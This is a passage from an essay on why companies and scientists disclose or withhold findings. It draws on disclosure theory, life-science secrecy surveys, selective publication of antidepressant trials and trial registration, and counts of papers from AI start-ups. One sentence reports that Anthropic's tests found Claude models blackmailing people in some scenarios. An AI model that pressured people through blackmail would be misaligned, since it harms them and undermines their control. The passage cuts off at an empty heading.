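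Buyers often cannot check a claim about an AI system the way they can count apples. A failure rate depends on the test questions, which the developer usually chooses. Grossman's example of a hard-to-verify claim is a doctor saying "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", and a statement that a model is "safe" is also hard to verify. If the developer with a 20% failure rate can announce a rate of 1% without fear of exposure, buyers will ignore all such announcements and go back to paying 83 for every system.

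Independent testing can make developers' claims credible if the evaluators get enough time and access. Grossman suggests a warranty for cases where buyers cannot verify quality but can see a breakdown. A developer could promise to pay 200 for each failure, which would cost the developer with a 1% failure rate 2 on average and the one with a 20% rate 40. Buyers would have good reason to distrust a developer that refused. But a warranty helps only if customers notice the failures, and a user who cannot find out whether the assistant checked a source will never ask for the payment.

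A developer can also publish many results and still mislead a busy reader. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only some of the available results, and finds that the seller reports the most favourable ones. If a developer has run ten tests and its customers will read only three results, it will show them the best three. Buyers in the model assume that the other seven went no better, but they don't learn how bad the worst one was. The next section describes this kind of selective reporting in drug trials.

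Unravelling also requires buyers to be suspicious when a developer publishes nothing. If they assume instead that nothing is wrong and pay 98, no developer gains by publishing. Anthropic drew hostile news coverage when it published tests in which its Claude models blackmailed people in some scenarios. Other companies' models may well have behaved the same way, but a company that published no such tests gave reporters nothing to write about. If the public criticises only the firms that report problems, other firms have a reason to withhold theirs.

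The most serious mismatch is that the buyer suffers the harm in the models, whereas a company that uses an AI system to write fraudulent-looking invoices or insecure software may pass most of the damage on to other people. Suppose the buyer bears only 20 of the 200 lost in each failure. Fully informed buyers would then pay 99.8, 99 and 96 for the three systems. The gap between the best and the worst shrinks from 38 to 3.8, so a proprietary cost of 4 is enough to stop every developer from disclosing, even though the 20% system does as much damage as before.

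A single customer would bear almost none of the total loss from a catastrophe that affected everyone, and one purchase hardly changes the risk, so even a customer who cares about the danger has little reason to pay more for a safer system. Market pressure may therefore work reasonably well for errors that annoy paying customers but badly for large-scale harm. Liability to the victims would restore some of this pressure, but only for damage up to what the company can pay.

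### Why firms might share safety findings anyway

Grossman assumed that sellers have no reputation to protect, to make the case for concealment as strong as possible. AI companies, however, expect to sell to the same customers again. In the market with six developers, hiding the bad result earns the tested 20% developer an extra 17. If buyers have a 60% chance of discovering the fault and would then withdraw later business worth 30, the developer's expected loss is 18, so it does better to disclose the result.

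Recruitment also gives developers a reason to report risks. Safety researchers, like other scientists, value the right to publish, and some will care whether their warnings reach the people at risk.

Companies in the same industry also share the losses from a serious accident. One developer's disaster could frighten away its competitors' customers or bring stricter regulation for everyone. Suppose an accident at any of three companies would cost each of them 50, and one company has found a fault and can reduce the chance of an accident by four percentage points by warning the others. The warning is worth 2 to each company, or 6 to all three. The company will give the warning if doing so costs it less than 2. If it costs 3, the company will keep quiet, although the industry as a whole would gain from the warning.

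An industry body can lower that cost by letting members exchange findings privately. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the leading American developers, exists partly for this purpose. Private exchange may well prevent accidents, but customers, academics and the public learn nothing from it.

### Safety methods as a competitive asset

The case for sharing is weaker when a company has found a way to fix a fault. A method that cuts the failure rate from 5% to 1% is design information. In the original example, it would raise the price of the system with the 5% failure rate from 90 to 98. If the developer published the method, competitors could make the same improvement and undercut the higher price. The previous section's reasoning about secrecy then applies in full, even though the method's only purpose is safety.

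Research that makes AI safer often also improves its commercial performance. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce the kind they prefer. Researchers developed the technique partly to make AI systems follow human intentions, and it helped turn language models into chatbots that companies could sell. Better ways of supervising a model on tasks that people find hard to check would probably also make the model more capable. Makers of self-driving cars face a similar choice about whether to share crash data, since knowing what causes crashes helps them build a car that people will buy.

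This argument applies most strongly to faults that customers care about, such as false answers and unreliable work. A method that only protects outsiders, for instance by making a rare catastrophe less likely, does little to raise the price of the system. A developer therefore loses little by publishing it, unless it fears that publication would help people misuse the system. But a company guided only by profit would also have little reason to develop such a method.

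## Surveys, natural experiments and drug trials in the life sciences

Biologists had to choose between publishing and selling about a generation before AI researchers did. From the late 1970s, professors of biology founded companies, universities patented their discoveries and drug firms paid for academic research. Since then, researchers have surveyed thousands of life scientists about what they withhold. They have also tracked what happened to a line of research when the rules of access changed, and compared the trials drug companies published with the results those companies gave the regulator.

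The surveys and the studies of access deal mainly with design information, such as a gene sequence or a strain of mouse. The drug trials are more relevant to warnings, because many of the results that were never published in a journal were disappointing for the company's own product.

### What scientists report withholding

Blumenthal and colleagues (1997) surveyed life scientists at the 50 American universities with the most funding from the National Institutes of Health. About 2,170 replied, of whom 410 (roughly a fifth) had delayed a publication by more than six months at least once in the previous three years. Krimsky (2018) adds, in lecture slides on scientific secrecy, that 9% of the survey's respondents had refused to share results or materials with other university scientists.

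Most of the delays had to do with patents, licences or keeping a lead over other laboratories. But 28% of the 410, about 115 people or 5% of everyone who replied, said they had wanted to delay undesired results. The survey did not establish whether these results pointed to a danger or merely contradicted a theory, and a delayed paper may still be published. Scientists may be reluctant to admit this motive even in a confidential survey, so 5% is probably an underestimate.

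Scientists who had begun to commercialise their own research had about three times the odds of having delayed a publication, compared with similar colleagues who had not. For those who only had a research relationship with a company, the odds were about a third higher. Blumenthal concluded that withholding was not widespread but was more common among the most productive and entrepreneurial faculty.

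Eric Campbell of Massachusetts General Hospital and his colleagues studied whether scientists share the data behind a paper after it is published. Their sample was 1,240 geneticists and 600 other life scientists at 100 universities, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Study examines data withholding in academic genetics* (2002). Among geneticists who had asked colleagues for information, data or materials behind a published finding, 47% had been refused at least once in three years.

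The 47% figure makes refusal sound more common than it was, since colleagues turned down only about 10% of requests. A geneticist who makes six requests, each with a 10% chance of refusal, has a 47% chance of being refused at least once. Even so, 28% of geneticists in Campbell's survey said they had been unable to confirm published research because someone had denied them the data.

Of the geneticists who admitted withholding data behind a published paper, 80% said that it would have taken too much effort to supply, 64% wanted to protect a junior colleague's chance to publish and 53% wanted to protect their own. Commerce was not the main reason they gave. The wish to protect future publications reflects the race for priority that economists of science describe, which also occurs in laboratories that have nothing to sell. In Agres's *Tying up Science*, the sociologist John P. Walsh says of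 the obstacles to sharing that "the problem is not patents per se".

Only 12% of Campbell's geneticists said they had refused a request, while 47% had been refused. *Data withholding and the next generation of scientists* reports a similar gap among 1,077 doctoral students and postdoctoral fellows in 2003. Of these, 23.0% had asked for and failed to get something connected with published research, but only 7.9% had turned down a request about their own. A few scientists with popular data could account for many refusals. People also remember being refused more easily than refusing, so surveys that ask only those who hold the information will tend to understate the problem.

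A later paper on the same survey, with Blumenthal as lead author, used a broader definition of withholding. According to HealthDay's *Secrecy Becoming Common in Scientific Research*, 44% of geneticists and 32% of other life scientists said they had withheld data. Those who had were more likely to have ties to industry beyond research funding. This fits the 1997 result, in which having a product of one's own mattered more than taking a company's money.

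### Computer science in comparison

Few of these surveys included computer scientists, but *Prepublication Disclosure of Scientific Results* (Thursby, Haeussler and colleagues, 2018) covered nine fields with one questionnaire. It asked 7,103 active faculty researchers whether they had disclosed results before publishing them, and why. The usual motives were to get feedback, claim credit and attract collaborators. Some also disclosed early to discourage others from working on the exact same problem.

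Physics World's *Most researchers disclose their results before publication* breaks survey responses down by field. About 75% of biologists, mathematicians, social scientists and agricultural researchers had shared results before publication, compared with 67% of physical scientists, 55% of engineers and about 40% of computer scientists. Only about 6% of all respondents disclosed early ideas before they were sure the results were valid.

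The low figure for computer science may partly reflect how the field publishes. Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, often within months of finishing the work, so they have less time to disclose early and less to gain from it. Carol Tenopir, an information scientist quoted by Physics World, points out that some publishers also prohibit early sharing. The survey also measured only when scientists disclosed results they meant to publish, so a researcher who presented every success at a workshop but never disclosed a failure would count as open.

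Thursby and colleagues estimate that differences in beliefs about norms, competition and commercialisation account for 70% of the variation in disclosure between nine fields. The figure covers all three influences together, so it does not show how much commercialisation alone contributes to secrecy. Nor does it apply to differences between individual scientists.

### Why association is not cause

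Suppose every scientist refuses one request in ten, whether or not they have commercial ties. A scientist who receives two requests in three years has a 19% chance of refusing at least once, and one who receives ten has a 65% chance. If productive scientists receive more requests and are also more likely to start companies, a survey will show that founders are more likely to have refused someone, even though starting a company did not make them more secretive.

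Researchers can adjust for productivity, as Blumenthal's team did by counting publications, but they can hardly adjust for how valuable a particular discovery is. A scientist with an unusually promising result has more reason to guard it from rival laboratories, and companies are more likely to approach that scientist. Secretive scientists may also be more drawn to business. In either case, commercial ties would be associated with secrecy, but banning scientists from founding companies would not make them share more.

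Interviews with synthetic biologists in Australia, reported in *"Open science" meets commercial realities*, give some evidence that commerce plays a part in what scientists disclose. One scientist, K, said that the university's commercialisation office wanted the research group to "say nothing" until a certain point in the patenting process. K objected that academics cannot work like that. Another, L, described university publication policies that favoured sharing everything and intellectual property policies that favoured sharing nothing, which left the group to decide where between them it wanted to be. Some scientists dealt with the pressure by going around the commercialisation office. These accounts show how the pressure arises, but a few interviews cannot show how often it changes what scientists publish.

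### Natural experiments with patents and mice

A natural experiment can give stronger evidence of causation. It compares discoveries affected by a rule change with similar ones that were not. If follow-on research diverges between the two groups after the change, the new rules are a plausible cause.

Fiona Murray and Scott Stern, two of the economists behind the bargaining model of publication, applied this idea to patent-paper pairs in 2007. A journal article typically appears a few years before the patent office grants the patent on the same discovery. Until then, other scientists can read the article, but nobody knows whether the owner will have an enforceable right. Murray and Stern took articles that *Nature Biotechnology* published from 1997 to 1999, about half of which had a matching American patent. They compared citations before and after the grant, using the unpatented articles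 to estimate how citations normally change with age.

Suppose that patented and unpatented articles each receive 10 citations a year before the patents are granted, and that afterwards the unpatented ones rise to 12 and the patented ones to 10.5. Citations to the patented articles have gone up, but they are 12.5% lower than if they had risen as much as the others. Murray and Stern found an actual shortfall of roughly 10 to 20%.

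The design compares each article with its own past, which addresses the concern that patented discoveries differ in quality from unpatented ones. It cannot show why citations are missing. Some scientists may have abandoned a project, while others may have continued but become more careful about what they cited. The articles also come from a single journal in a field unusually close to industry. The effect is modest, and most of the follow-on work went ahead despite the patents.

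Murray returned to the subject in 2016 with Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont, Julian Kolev and Stern to study what happened when restrictions were lifted. Two techniques for engineering mice had become important in medical research. One produces mice prone to cancer (the OncoMouse), and the other, Cre-lox, lets researchers switch off a gene in a chosen tissue. The chemical company DuPont controlled the rights to both and attached conditions that many academics disliked, including claims on later discoveries. In 1998 and 1999 the NIH reached agreements with DuPont that let academic scientists use the mice on much easier terms.

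The economists compared research building on these mice with research on other engineered mice that the agreements did not affect. Follow-on work on the freed mice increased significantly, and much of the increase came from people who took the research in new directions. This fits the earlier model by Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, in which academic freedom is most valuable at the early stages of a line of research. When access is expensive or requires negotiation, people with an untried idea are the most likely to drop out, because the idea would not justify the trouble.

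The mouse agreements changed access more than disclosure. The papers describing the mice were already public, but laboratories lacked the mice and permission to use them. The nearest equivalent in AI is a developer releasing the weights of a model it has already described in a paper. An outside group with an unusual idea about how the model might fail could then test it. It is unknown whether the response would be as large, since running a big model can cost far more than keeping mice.

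### Celera and the public genome project

In the late 1990s, the company Celera and the publicly funded Human Genome Project were both sequencing the human genome. The public project required its laboratories to post new sequence online within 24 hours, and anyone could use it for any purpose. Celera intended to earn money from its data. Academics could view the data for free but had to accept limits on sharing it, and companies needed a licence to use it commercially.

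Disclosure through patents was much slower than through the public project. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Secrecy and publication* describes a 2002 American bill that would have required patent applicants who had used federal money to release gene sequences within 30 days of applying, instead of the usual 18 months.

The public project later sequenced the genes that Celera had reached first, and by 2003 all of them were free to use. Celera's restrictions on any one gene therefore lasted about two years at most. In a 2013 study, the economist Heidi Williams compared about 1,700 genes that only Celera had sequenced by 2001 with genes the public project had already released, and counted the scientific papers and diagnostic tests that followed for each gene. Celera's genes had 20 to 30% fewer of both. The gap was still visible years after the restrictions ended.

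Celera did not choose its genes at random, and if they were less interesting, they would have attracted less research anyway. Williams therefore also followed individual genes over time and found that research on a gene increased once it entered the public domain. A lack of interest in Celera's genes does not easily explain that increase. A short head start could have lasting effects because scientists tend to work on genes that others have already written about.

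The study became well known as evidence that intellectual property slows down research, but Williams's own later work limits that conclusion. In 2019, she and Bhaven Sampat compared human genes in successful patent applications with genes in failed ones. Since successful applications may involve better discoveries, they also compared genes in applications assigned to lenient examiners with genes in applications assigned to strict ones. Examiners are assigned almost at random, so a difference between these two groups would probably be due to the patents. Neither comparison showed a sizeable average effect of patents on follow-on research or product development.

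The two results can both be right. Patent applications become public whether or not the office grants the patent, so Sampat and Williams were comparing genes that scientists could read about equally well, with and without someone's right to exclude others. Celera withheld the data itself, or at least made it awkward to use. Together, the studies suggest that restricting information harms later research more than owning a right over public information does. But the settings differ, and Murray and Stern did find some harm after patents were granted. Academic biologists also often ignore patents, and patent owners seldom sue them.

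An AI firm that keeps its training method secret is closer to Celera than to the owner of a gene patent. However, these studies counted papers, citations and tests that built on something useful, and none measured whether the owner of a discovery had hidden a fault in it. It is reasonable to guess that restrictions also reduce the number of outsiders who look for faults, but the natural experiments do not test that.

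### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

Drug trials offer a direct test of what companies choose to publish. Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug works. It must register with the agency every trial it intends to use to support its application, and state in advance which outcome will determine whether the drug worked and how it will analyse the data. It then submits the results, including the raw data, and the agency's statisticians check them. The company decides for itself whether to also submit a trial to a journal.

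Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared the FDA's reviews of antidepressant trials with the journal articles on those trials. Erick Turner, a psychiatrist, had once worked as a medical reviewer at the FDA. His team extracted the results of 74 trials with 12,564 patients from the agency's reviews of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004. They then searched for a journal article on each trial and, when they found none, contacted the company, eventually by certified letter with a deadline.

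| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive, against the FDA's judgement | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| All | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

("Questionable" trials include those that missed their main outcome but succeeded on several lesser ones.)

A doctor who read every article would have seen 51 trials, of which 48, or 94%, appeared to favour the drug. The FDA judged 38 of 74 trials positive, or 51%. Two practices contributed about equally to this gap. Leaving trials out raised the apparent success rate from 51% to 73%, because the FDA had judged 37 of the 51 published trials positive. Presenting disappointing trials as successes then raised it from 73% to 94%.

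In all 11 cases of recasting, the drug had failed to beat the placebo clearly on the outcome the company named in advance, and the article replaced that outcome with another that had a favourable result. Two of the articles still mentioned the original outcome further down, and nine omitted it. Every number in such an article could be accurate, so a reader would need the original plan to notice that the authors had switched outcomes after seeing the results.

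Selective reporting also made the drugs seem stronger. Turner and his team measured each drug's advantage over placebo in standard deviations, so that trials using different depression scales could be compared. A value around 0.2 counts as small and one around 0.5 as medium. The average advantage was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, an inflation of 32%. The inflation for individual drugs ranged from 11% to 69%.

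Turner and colleagues found that each of the 12 drugs beat placebo when they combined all its trials, and they did not conclude that the drugs were useless. A drug that works can easily have a trial without a clear result. The harm was that doctors and patients were weighing side effects and cost against an exaggerated benefit.

It is also unclear whether companies never submitted the missing trials or editors turned them down as uninteresting. The unpublished trials were about as large as the published ones, so size does not explain why they went unpublished. Turner's team left out articles that covered several trials at once, so some of the trials they counted as unpublished had appeared in those articles.

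The parallel with AI has a further limit, because the study looked at whether the drugs worked, not whether they caused harm. There are signs that harms are reported no more reliably. Turner and colleagues mention reports of selective publication on the painkiller Vioxx and on the use of antidepressants in children. In separate work, they also found that journal articles on the older antidepressants often reported serious adverse events incompletely or inconsistently with the FDA's information. But nobody has a figure for harms as clear as the 94% against 51% for efficacy.

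Drug companies could benefit from hiding the failed trials because doctors did not know that the trials existed. A company with three good trials and three bad ones looked just like a company that had run only the three good ones. Hiding the bad ones would have been pointless if doctors had treated the company's silence as bad news, as buyers do in the theory of disclosure. An AI developer that publishes only its best test results in a system card benefits in the same way, as long as readers do not know about the others.

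### Registering trials before the results are known

Trial registration is meant to counter both the failure to publish trials and the switching of outcomes. Before a trial begins, the researchers enter its design and primary outcome, the one result by which they will judge the treatment, in a public register. Outsiders can then see that the trial exists even if nobody publishes it, and can check whether the article reports the registered outcome.

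The second function matters because large trials measure many outcomes. Suppose a drug does nothing, and researchers measure ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of appearing significant by luck. The chance that at least one appears significant is 40%. Researchers who can choose their main outcome after seeing the results could therefore report a positive trial for 40% of useless drugs, compared with 5% if they must choose beforehand.

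The American register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000 under a 1997 law, but at first many researchers did not use it. In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would refuse to publish trials that had not been registered in advance. When the rule took effect in 2005, the number of registrations rose by 73% in five months. A 2007 law required registration for many trials and added a public database for basic results.

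In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), part of the NIH. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none of which had been registered in advance, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, all of which had been registered before publication, only 2 (8%) did.

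Unpublished trials cannot explain much of this drop. Kaplan and Irvin chose large public trials because researchers almost always publish them. They suspect that before 2000 investigators could pick their best result and present it as the main one. In support, 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If investigators had been able to present those as their main results, the later success rate might have been close to the earlier one.

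They also checked some rival explanations. About 60% of trials in both periods tested the treatment against a placebo, so the later trials did not face tougher comparisons. Industry money should have made the results more favourable, and 23 of the 25 later trials had some industry support or free medicines. But ordinary care for heart patients improved over those decades, which leaves a new treatment less room to help. The institute also took a more direct part in running the later trials.

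Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show that registration caused the change. None of the trials before 2000 were registered and all the later ones were, so no comparison within either period can separate the effect of registration from that of everything else that changed. Their list of trials also shows that funding for 18 of the 25 later trials had begun before 2000, when the register did not yet exist, so those investigators registered after they had started but before they published. Registration may still have held them to their plans, but for most of the sample it did not work as its advocates describe.

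A success rate of 8% is low even for very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* collected 120 of them from across medicine, and 33, or about 28%, significantly favoured the new treatment on the primary outcome. Most very large trials therefore fail to show a significant benefit, with or without selective reporting, and the 57% rate was probably inflated. It is unclear how much of the fall to 8% was due to more honest reporting and how much to the choice of treatments.

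### Newer antidepressants

In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the original comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The drugs were tested in 30 trials with 13,747 patients. The FDA judged half of the trials positive, about the same proportion as before.

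| | Older drugs | Newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 74 | 30 |
| Share that the FDA judged positive | 51% | 50% |
| Unfavourable trials that journals reported as such | 11% | 47% |
| Advantage over placebo, FDA data | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Advantage over placebo, journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

(The 11% is from the 2022 paper, which counts 4 of 37 older trials. The count in the 2008 paper was 3 of 36, or 8%.)

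All 15 positive trials appeared in journals as positive. Journals reported 7 of the other 15 accurately, and 6 were never published. The company behind the remaining 2 pooled them in one article, which handled dropouts differently and reported a significant benefit. The separate results appeared on the fifth page of the article's results section. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* examines this practice across 105 antidepressant trials, 51 of which the FDA had not considered positive.

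The improvement is large but imprecisely estimated. The odds of accurate publication were 6.6 times higher for an unfavourable trial of a newer drug than for one of an older drug, though with so few trials the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 26. The inflation of the drugs' effect halved from 0.10 to 0.05. It disappeared when Turner and his co-authors counted only the doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved, but those doses had also done best in trials.

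Their list of trials also allows a rough test of the effect of registration. It gives a public registry number for 22 of the 30 trials, all of which were published in some form. Six of the eight trials without a number remained unpublished. Among the unfavourable trials alone, journals accurately reported 6 of the 8 with a number and 1 of the 7 without. This is what one would expect if companies find it harder to hide a trial that the public can look up. But five of the six unpublished trials concerned a single drug, vilazodone, so the pattern may reflect that drug's history more than the effect of registration.

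Turner and colleagues think that the new rules played a major role, but they acknowledge that companies might have changed anyway. Selective reporting of antidepressant trials had led to lawsuits and bad publicity, some of it due to Turner's own 2008 paper. Enforcement has also been weak. By 2022, companies and universities that failed to report results on time had run up more than $5 billion in potential fines, which the government had not collected. Many journals that officially require registration still print unregistered trials.

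Registered Reports are a more thorough remedy. Under this system, researchers submit their question and methods, and the journal makes a preliminary decision to publish before anyone knows the result. More than 300 journals offered this by late 2021, although the major medical journals have been slow to adopt it. Reviewers at AI conferences expect a negative result to overturn a popular belief, so such a system would make it much easier to publish a safety test there that simply went badly.

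### Why anyone could make the comparison

Turner's team could count the unpublished trials because companies had already submitted them to the FDA. As *Effectiveness of antidepressants* points out, the FDA's files cover every trial that a company registered in support of its application, published or not, and leave less room for manipulating the analysis. Companies submitted the trials because they could not sell the drug otherwise. They also had to name the primary outcome before they knew the result, so Turner's team did not have to guess what each trial was meant to show.

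The fact that the FDA had the results did little for doctors by itself. The agency had known about the failed trials of Prozac, the earliest drug in the sample, since about 1987, but two decades passed before anyone published the full comparison. Reviews of the four newer drugs were on the agency's website, but for the eight older ones Turner relied on paper copies that colleagues had obtained through freedom-of-information requests. Confidential reporting to a regulator may keep a dangerous product off the market, but it does not correct the public record unless outsiders can read the reports.

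The method also misses early-stage work. Turner's samples contain only the middle and late trials of drugs that won approval. If a start-up abandoned a compound after an alarming result in its first patients, the samples would not include that result, even though another company might later try a similar compound. Medical testing is also easier to supervise than AI research. A trial needs patients and ethical approval and takes months or years, whereas an AI developer can test a model many times in an afternoon and delete the results.

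Without the FDA's files, Turner would have seen only the 51 published antidepressant trials, 48 of them favourable, and could not have told whether the drugs worked reliably or their makers had published selectively. Outside researchers who study AI companies are usually in that position. They can count papers and check system cards against a list of what a good one should contain, but they seldom have a list of the tests the company ran.

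## Counts and audits of what AI companies disclose

Researchers can count papers, audit documents, or compare the date of a launch or an accident with the date outsiders learned about the risks. A recent count of AI companies' papers originated in a scandal at a blood-testing company.

### Theranos and stealth research

Theranos, an American start-up, claimed it could run hundreds of common blood tests on a tiny drop of blood, and investors valued it at $9 billion. In *Stealth research*, Ioannidis (2015) observed that the company had appeared in *The Wall Street Journal*, *Fortune* and *Forbes* but not in the peer-reviewed biomedical literature. A search of PubMed, the main index of that literature, found only two unrelated articles by Theranos employees.

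John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor who studies the reliability of published research, used "stealth research" to mean work that a company promotes without publishing it in peer-reviewed journals. According to The Stanford Daily, Theranos's lawyers tried to persuade him to soften his criticism, arguing that the company was successfully obtaining FDA approval. In October 2015 the journalist John Carreyrou exposed the faults in Theranos's science. The company closed in 2018, and its founder later went to prison.

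Ioannidis told MedCity News (*Health unicorns' valuations often outweigh their body of peer-reviewed research, study finds*) that peer review would have made Theranos's problems clear early on. It might have, if Theranos had submitted an honest comparison with ordinary blood tests, but publication does not rule out fraud. Acerta Pharma, a drug company that AstraZeneca bought for more than $7 billion, published research, including one highly cited paper, but The Stanford Daily reports that preclinical data for its main leukaemia drug was fabricated.

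In 2019 Ioannidis and two colleagues looked at 47 health companies that had reached a valuation of $1 billion while still private. The 18 that were still private had published 425 papers, 34 of them highly cited. The other 29, mostly biotechnology and drug companies, had since left the group and had published 413 papers, 47 of them highly cited. Healthcare Dive reports that Adaptive Biotechnologies and the genetic-testing company 23andMe produced 196 of the 425 papers, and that 10 of the 18 private companies had no highly cited papers.

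Racquel Bracken of the investment firm Venrock objected that the sample consisted largely of technology companies with little biology to publish. Eli Cahan, one of the researchers, replied that fewer than a third were digital health companies. Another investor, Nina Kjellson of Canaan Partners, argued that private biomedical research has other checks and that writing papers would burden start-ups unnecessarily. Ioannidis thought a single well-documented paper supporting a company's main claim could be enough.

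He and his colleagues also argued that publishing does not endanger patented inventions. The argument is reasonable for drugs but much weaker for AI training methods, which patents protect poorly.

A company's paper count may reveal little about its risks. Intarcia Therapeutics, a company in the sample then worth $5.5 billion, had published six papers related to its leading product. But when the FDA rejected its manufacturing plan, Intarcia did not explain the agency's concerns or how it would address them.

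### Papers from billion-dollar AI companies

In July 2026 Ioannidis, Quentin Loisel and Alejandro Sandoval-Lentisco applied the same approach to AI. Their preprint, *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*, had not yet been peer reviewed. According to Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers*, it covers 317 AI companies worth at least $1 billion and the papers they published from 1998 to 2025. The researchers focused on papers that a company had led, rather than those it had only contributed to.

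Of the 317 companies, 166 (52%) had led no paper, and only 24 had led one with more than 200 citations. Sixteen companies produced 60% of the papers and received 92% of the citations. OpenAI received 39% of the citations, and the Chinese facial-recognition company Megvii received 27%. In 2025, the 317 companies led 950 of the world's 919,486 AI papers, or about 0.1%.

The headline that half of these companies have published "zero" papers is too strong, because a company that has never led a paper may still have co-written several. The 0.1% is also hard to interpret without a comparison, since the world total includes AI papers from every university. It does not measure industry's share of AI research, because the 317 companies exclude the technology giants that publish most. A commenter on Hacker News, an online forum for programmers, pointed out that Google is missing because it is not a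 start-up.

Loisel and his colleagues found almost no correlation (0.017) between a company's valuation and its number of papers. They concluded that investors give virtually no weight to a company's academic record and rely on private information or other criteria.

This does not necessarily contradict the idea that a young company publishes to gain credibility with investors, because every company in the sample was already worth $1 billion. Papers could help a start-up raise its first few million dollars but make no difference to its valuation later. To test this, researchers would need to include start-ups that never reached $1 billion.

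### Blog posts, code and weights

A count of papers misses whatever a company publishes in other forms. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* with OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research that omits papers companies publish only on their own websites. OpenAlex held no papers from Anthropic, although the company had produced dozens. Strauss and colleagues had to collect Anthropic's and OpenAI's work from the companies' websites.

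In the Hacker News discussion, people who said they worked at start-ups gave reasons for not publishing. One said they had spent three years trying to get new results into leading journals before the company gave up and posted a preprint. This person's next start-up publishes nothing, partly because of that experience and partly for fear that OpenAI or Anthropic would copy six months of work. It shows its papers to investors along with its sales pitch. Another commenter's company releases some code and publishes blog posts but not papers.

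These comments are anonymous and cannot show how common each reason is, but they show that two companies with no papers can differ greatly in what they disclose. Outsiders know nothing about the first company's results, but they can run the second company's code.

Loisel and his colleagues defend papers because papers let other researchers repeat the work, test its claims and find its limits. A technical report with code and data can do the same without appearing in a journal. Counting a blog post with a chart of favourable results as a publication would make the company look more open than it is, because other researchers cannot use the post to make those checks.

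Many AI start-ups also build their products on another company's model. A start-up that sells a legal assistant based on a rented model may have no new training method to describe, which would explain why it has no papers. But it will learn how often the assistant invents a court case, and that information would help lawyers who use similar products. The lack of papers therefore hides little about the product's design but possibly a good deal of evaluation information.

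### Companies at an earlier stage

Most companies worth $1 billion are well past the point at which a research team chooses between a paper and a product. Etzioni's *The Virgin Unicorns* describes some exceptions, a group of very highly valued AI companies that have no revenue yet. He compares them to biotechnology firms, which often spend a decade on research before they sell anything. Biotechnology investors typically pay in instalments that depend on specific scientific results, so they see the evidence regularly even if the public sees none. Etzioni says the AI companies are not financed this way.

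A smaller study better reflects ordinary start-ups. *Voice is the New Blood* (Blatter, Gallois and colleagues, 2025) examined web pages, captured in early 2023, from 25 companies that use AI to detect or monitor disease from a person's voice. Seventeen (68%) did not describe the recordings they had trained their systems on. Only one of the other eight thoroughly explained how it had collected its recordings.

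The companies were much more forthcoming about benefits. Nineteen of the 25 described their products as easy to use or efficient, and 15 as cost-effective. Some gave figures such as "92% accuracy". Such a figure means little without a description of the people tested. If 5% of them have the disease, a system that classifies everyone as healthy is 95% accurate but detects no cases. A system that works well on recordings from one clinic may also fail on people who have a different accent or use a cheaper microphone.

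Blatter and colleagues excluded blog posts and linked academic papers, so some of the 17 companies may have described their data elsewhere. The researchers attribute the companies' silence mainly to a lack of clear standards and rules for collecting voice data, which gives start-ups no incentive to publish the details. This fits the theory of disclosure, in which a company benefits from silence as long as buyers do not treat it as a bad sign. The study cannot show what the companies knew about the weaknesses of their systems.

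### The safety topics that companies and universities study

Even companies that publish a lot may avoid certain subjects. Strauss and colleagues compared research from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with research from six American universities, including Stanford, MIT and Berkeley. They picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. They used an OpenAI model to help identify these papers and sort them into eight categories, and ran keyword searches for specific risks.

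Safety as a whole made up a larger share of the companies' papers than of the universities'. It was the subject of 383 company papers (15% to 18% of their total) and 795 university papers (12% to 13%). The percentages are ranges because the study's totals can be read in two ways. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also each received far more citations for their safety work than any of the six universities.

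Company research increasingly concentrated on alignment (training a model to behave as intended) and on testing models before release. Research on ethics and bias had become almost entirely academic by the end of the period. Strauss and colleagues also searched for work on harm from systems already in use, such as misinformation, manipulation, errors in medical or financial advice, and copyright violations, and found that only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with these problems.

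Strauss and colleagues suggest that companies have economic reasons not to look for or publicise findings that could reduce sales or attract regulators. Alignment research can improve the product, whereas a paper showing that the company's own chatbot gives dangerous medical advice could help someone suing the company.

But the corresponding figure for the universities was only 6%. Academics have no chatbot to protect, so commercial interest cannot explain why they too published so little on these harms. Strauss and colleagues point to a second cause that affects academics more. Companies hold the records of what users ask, how the model replies and what goes wrong, and outsiders rarely see them. If the companies released more of this data, universities could do much of the missing research.

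The comparison also leaves out some of what companies disclose. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, where developers now report many of their safety tests. They mention a report in which Anthropic disclosed that criminals had used its Claude models for recruitment fraud and malware. The keyword searches covered only titles and abstracts, so they would miss a paper that discussed medical errors only in its main text. The 4% is therefore a rough measure of what companies chose as the main subject of their papers.

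### Researchers who move to industry

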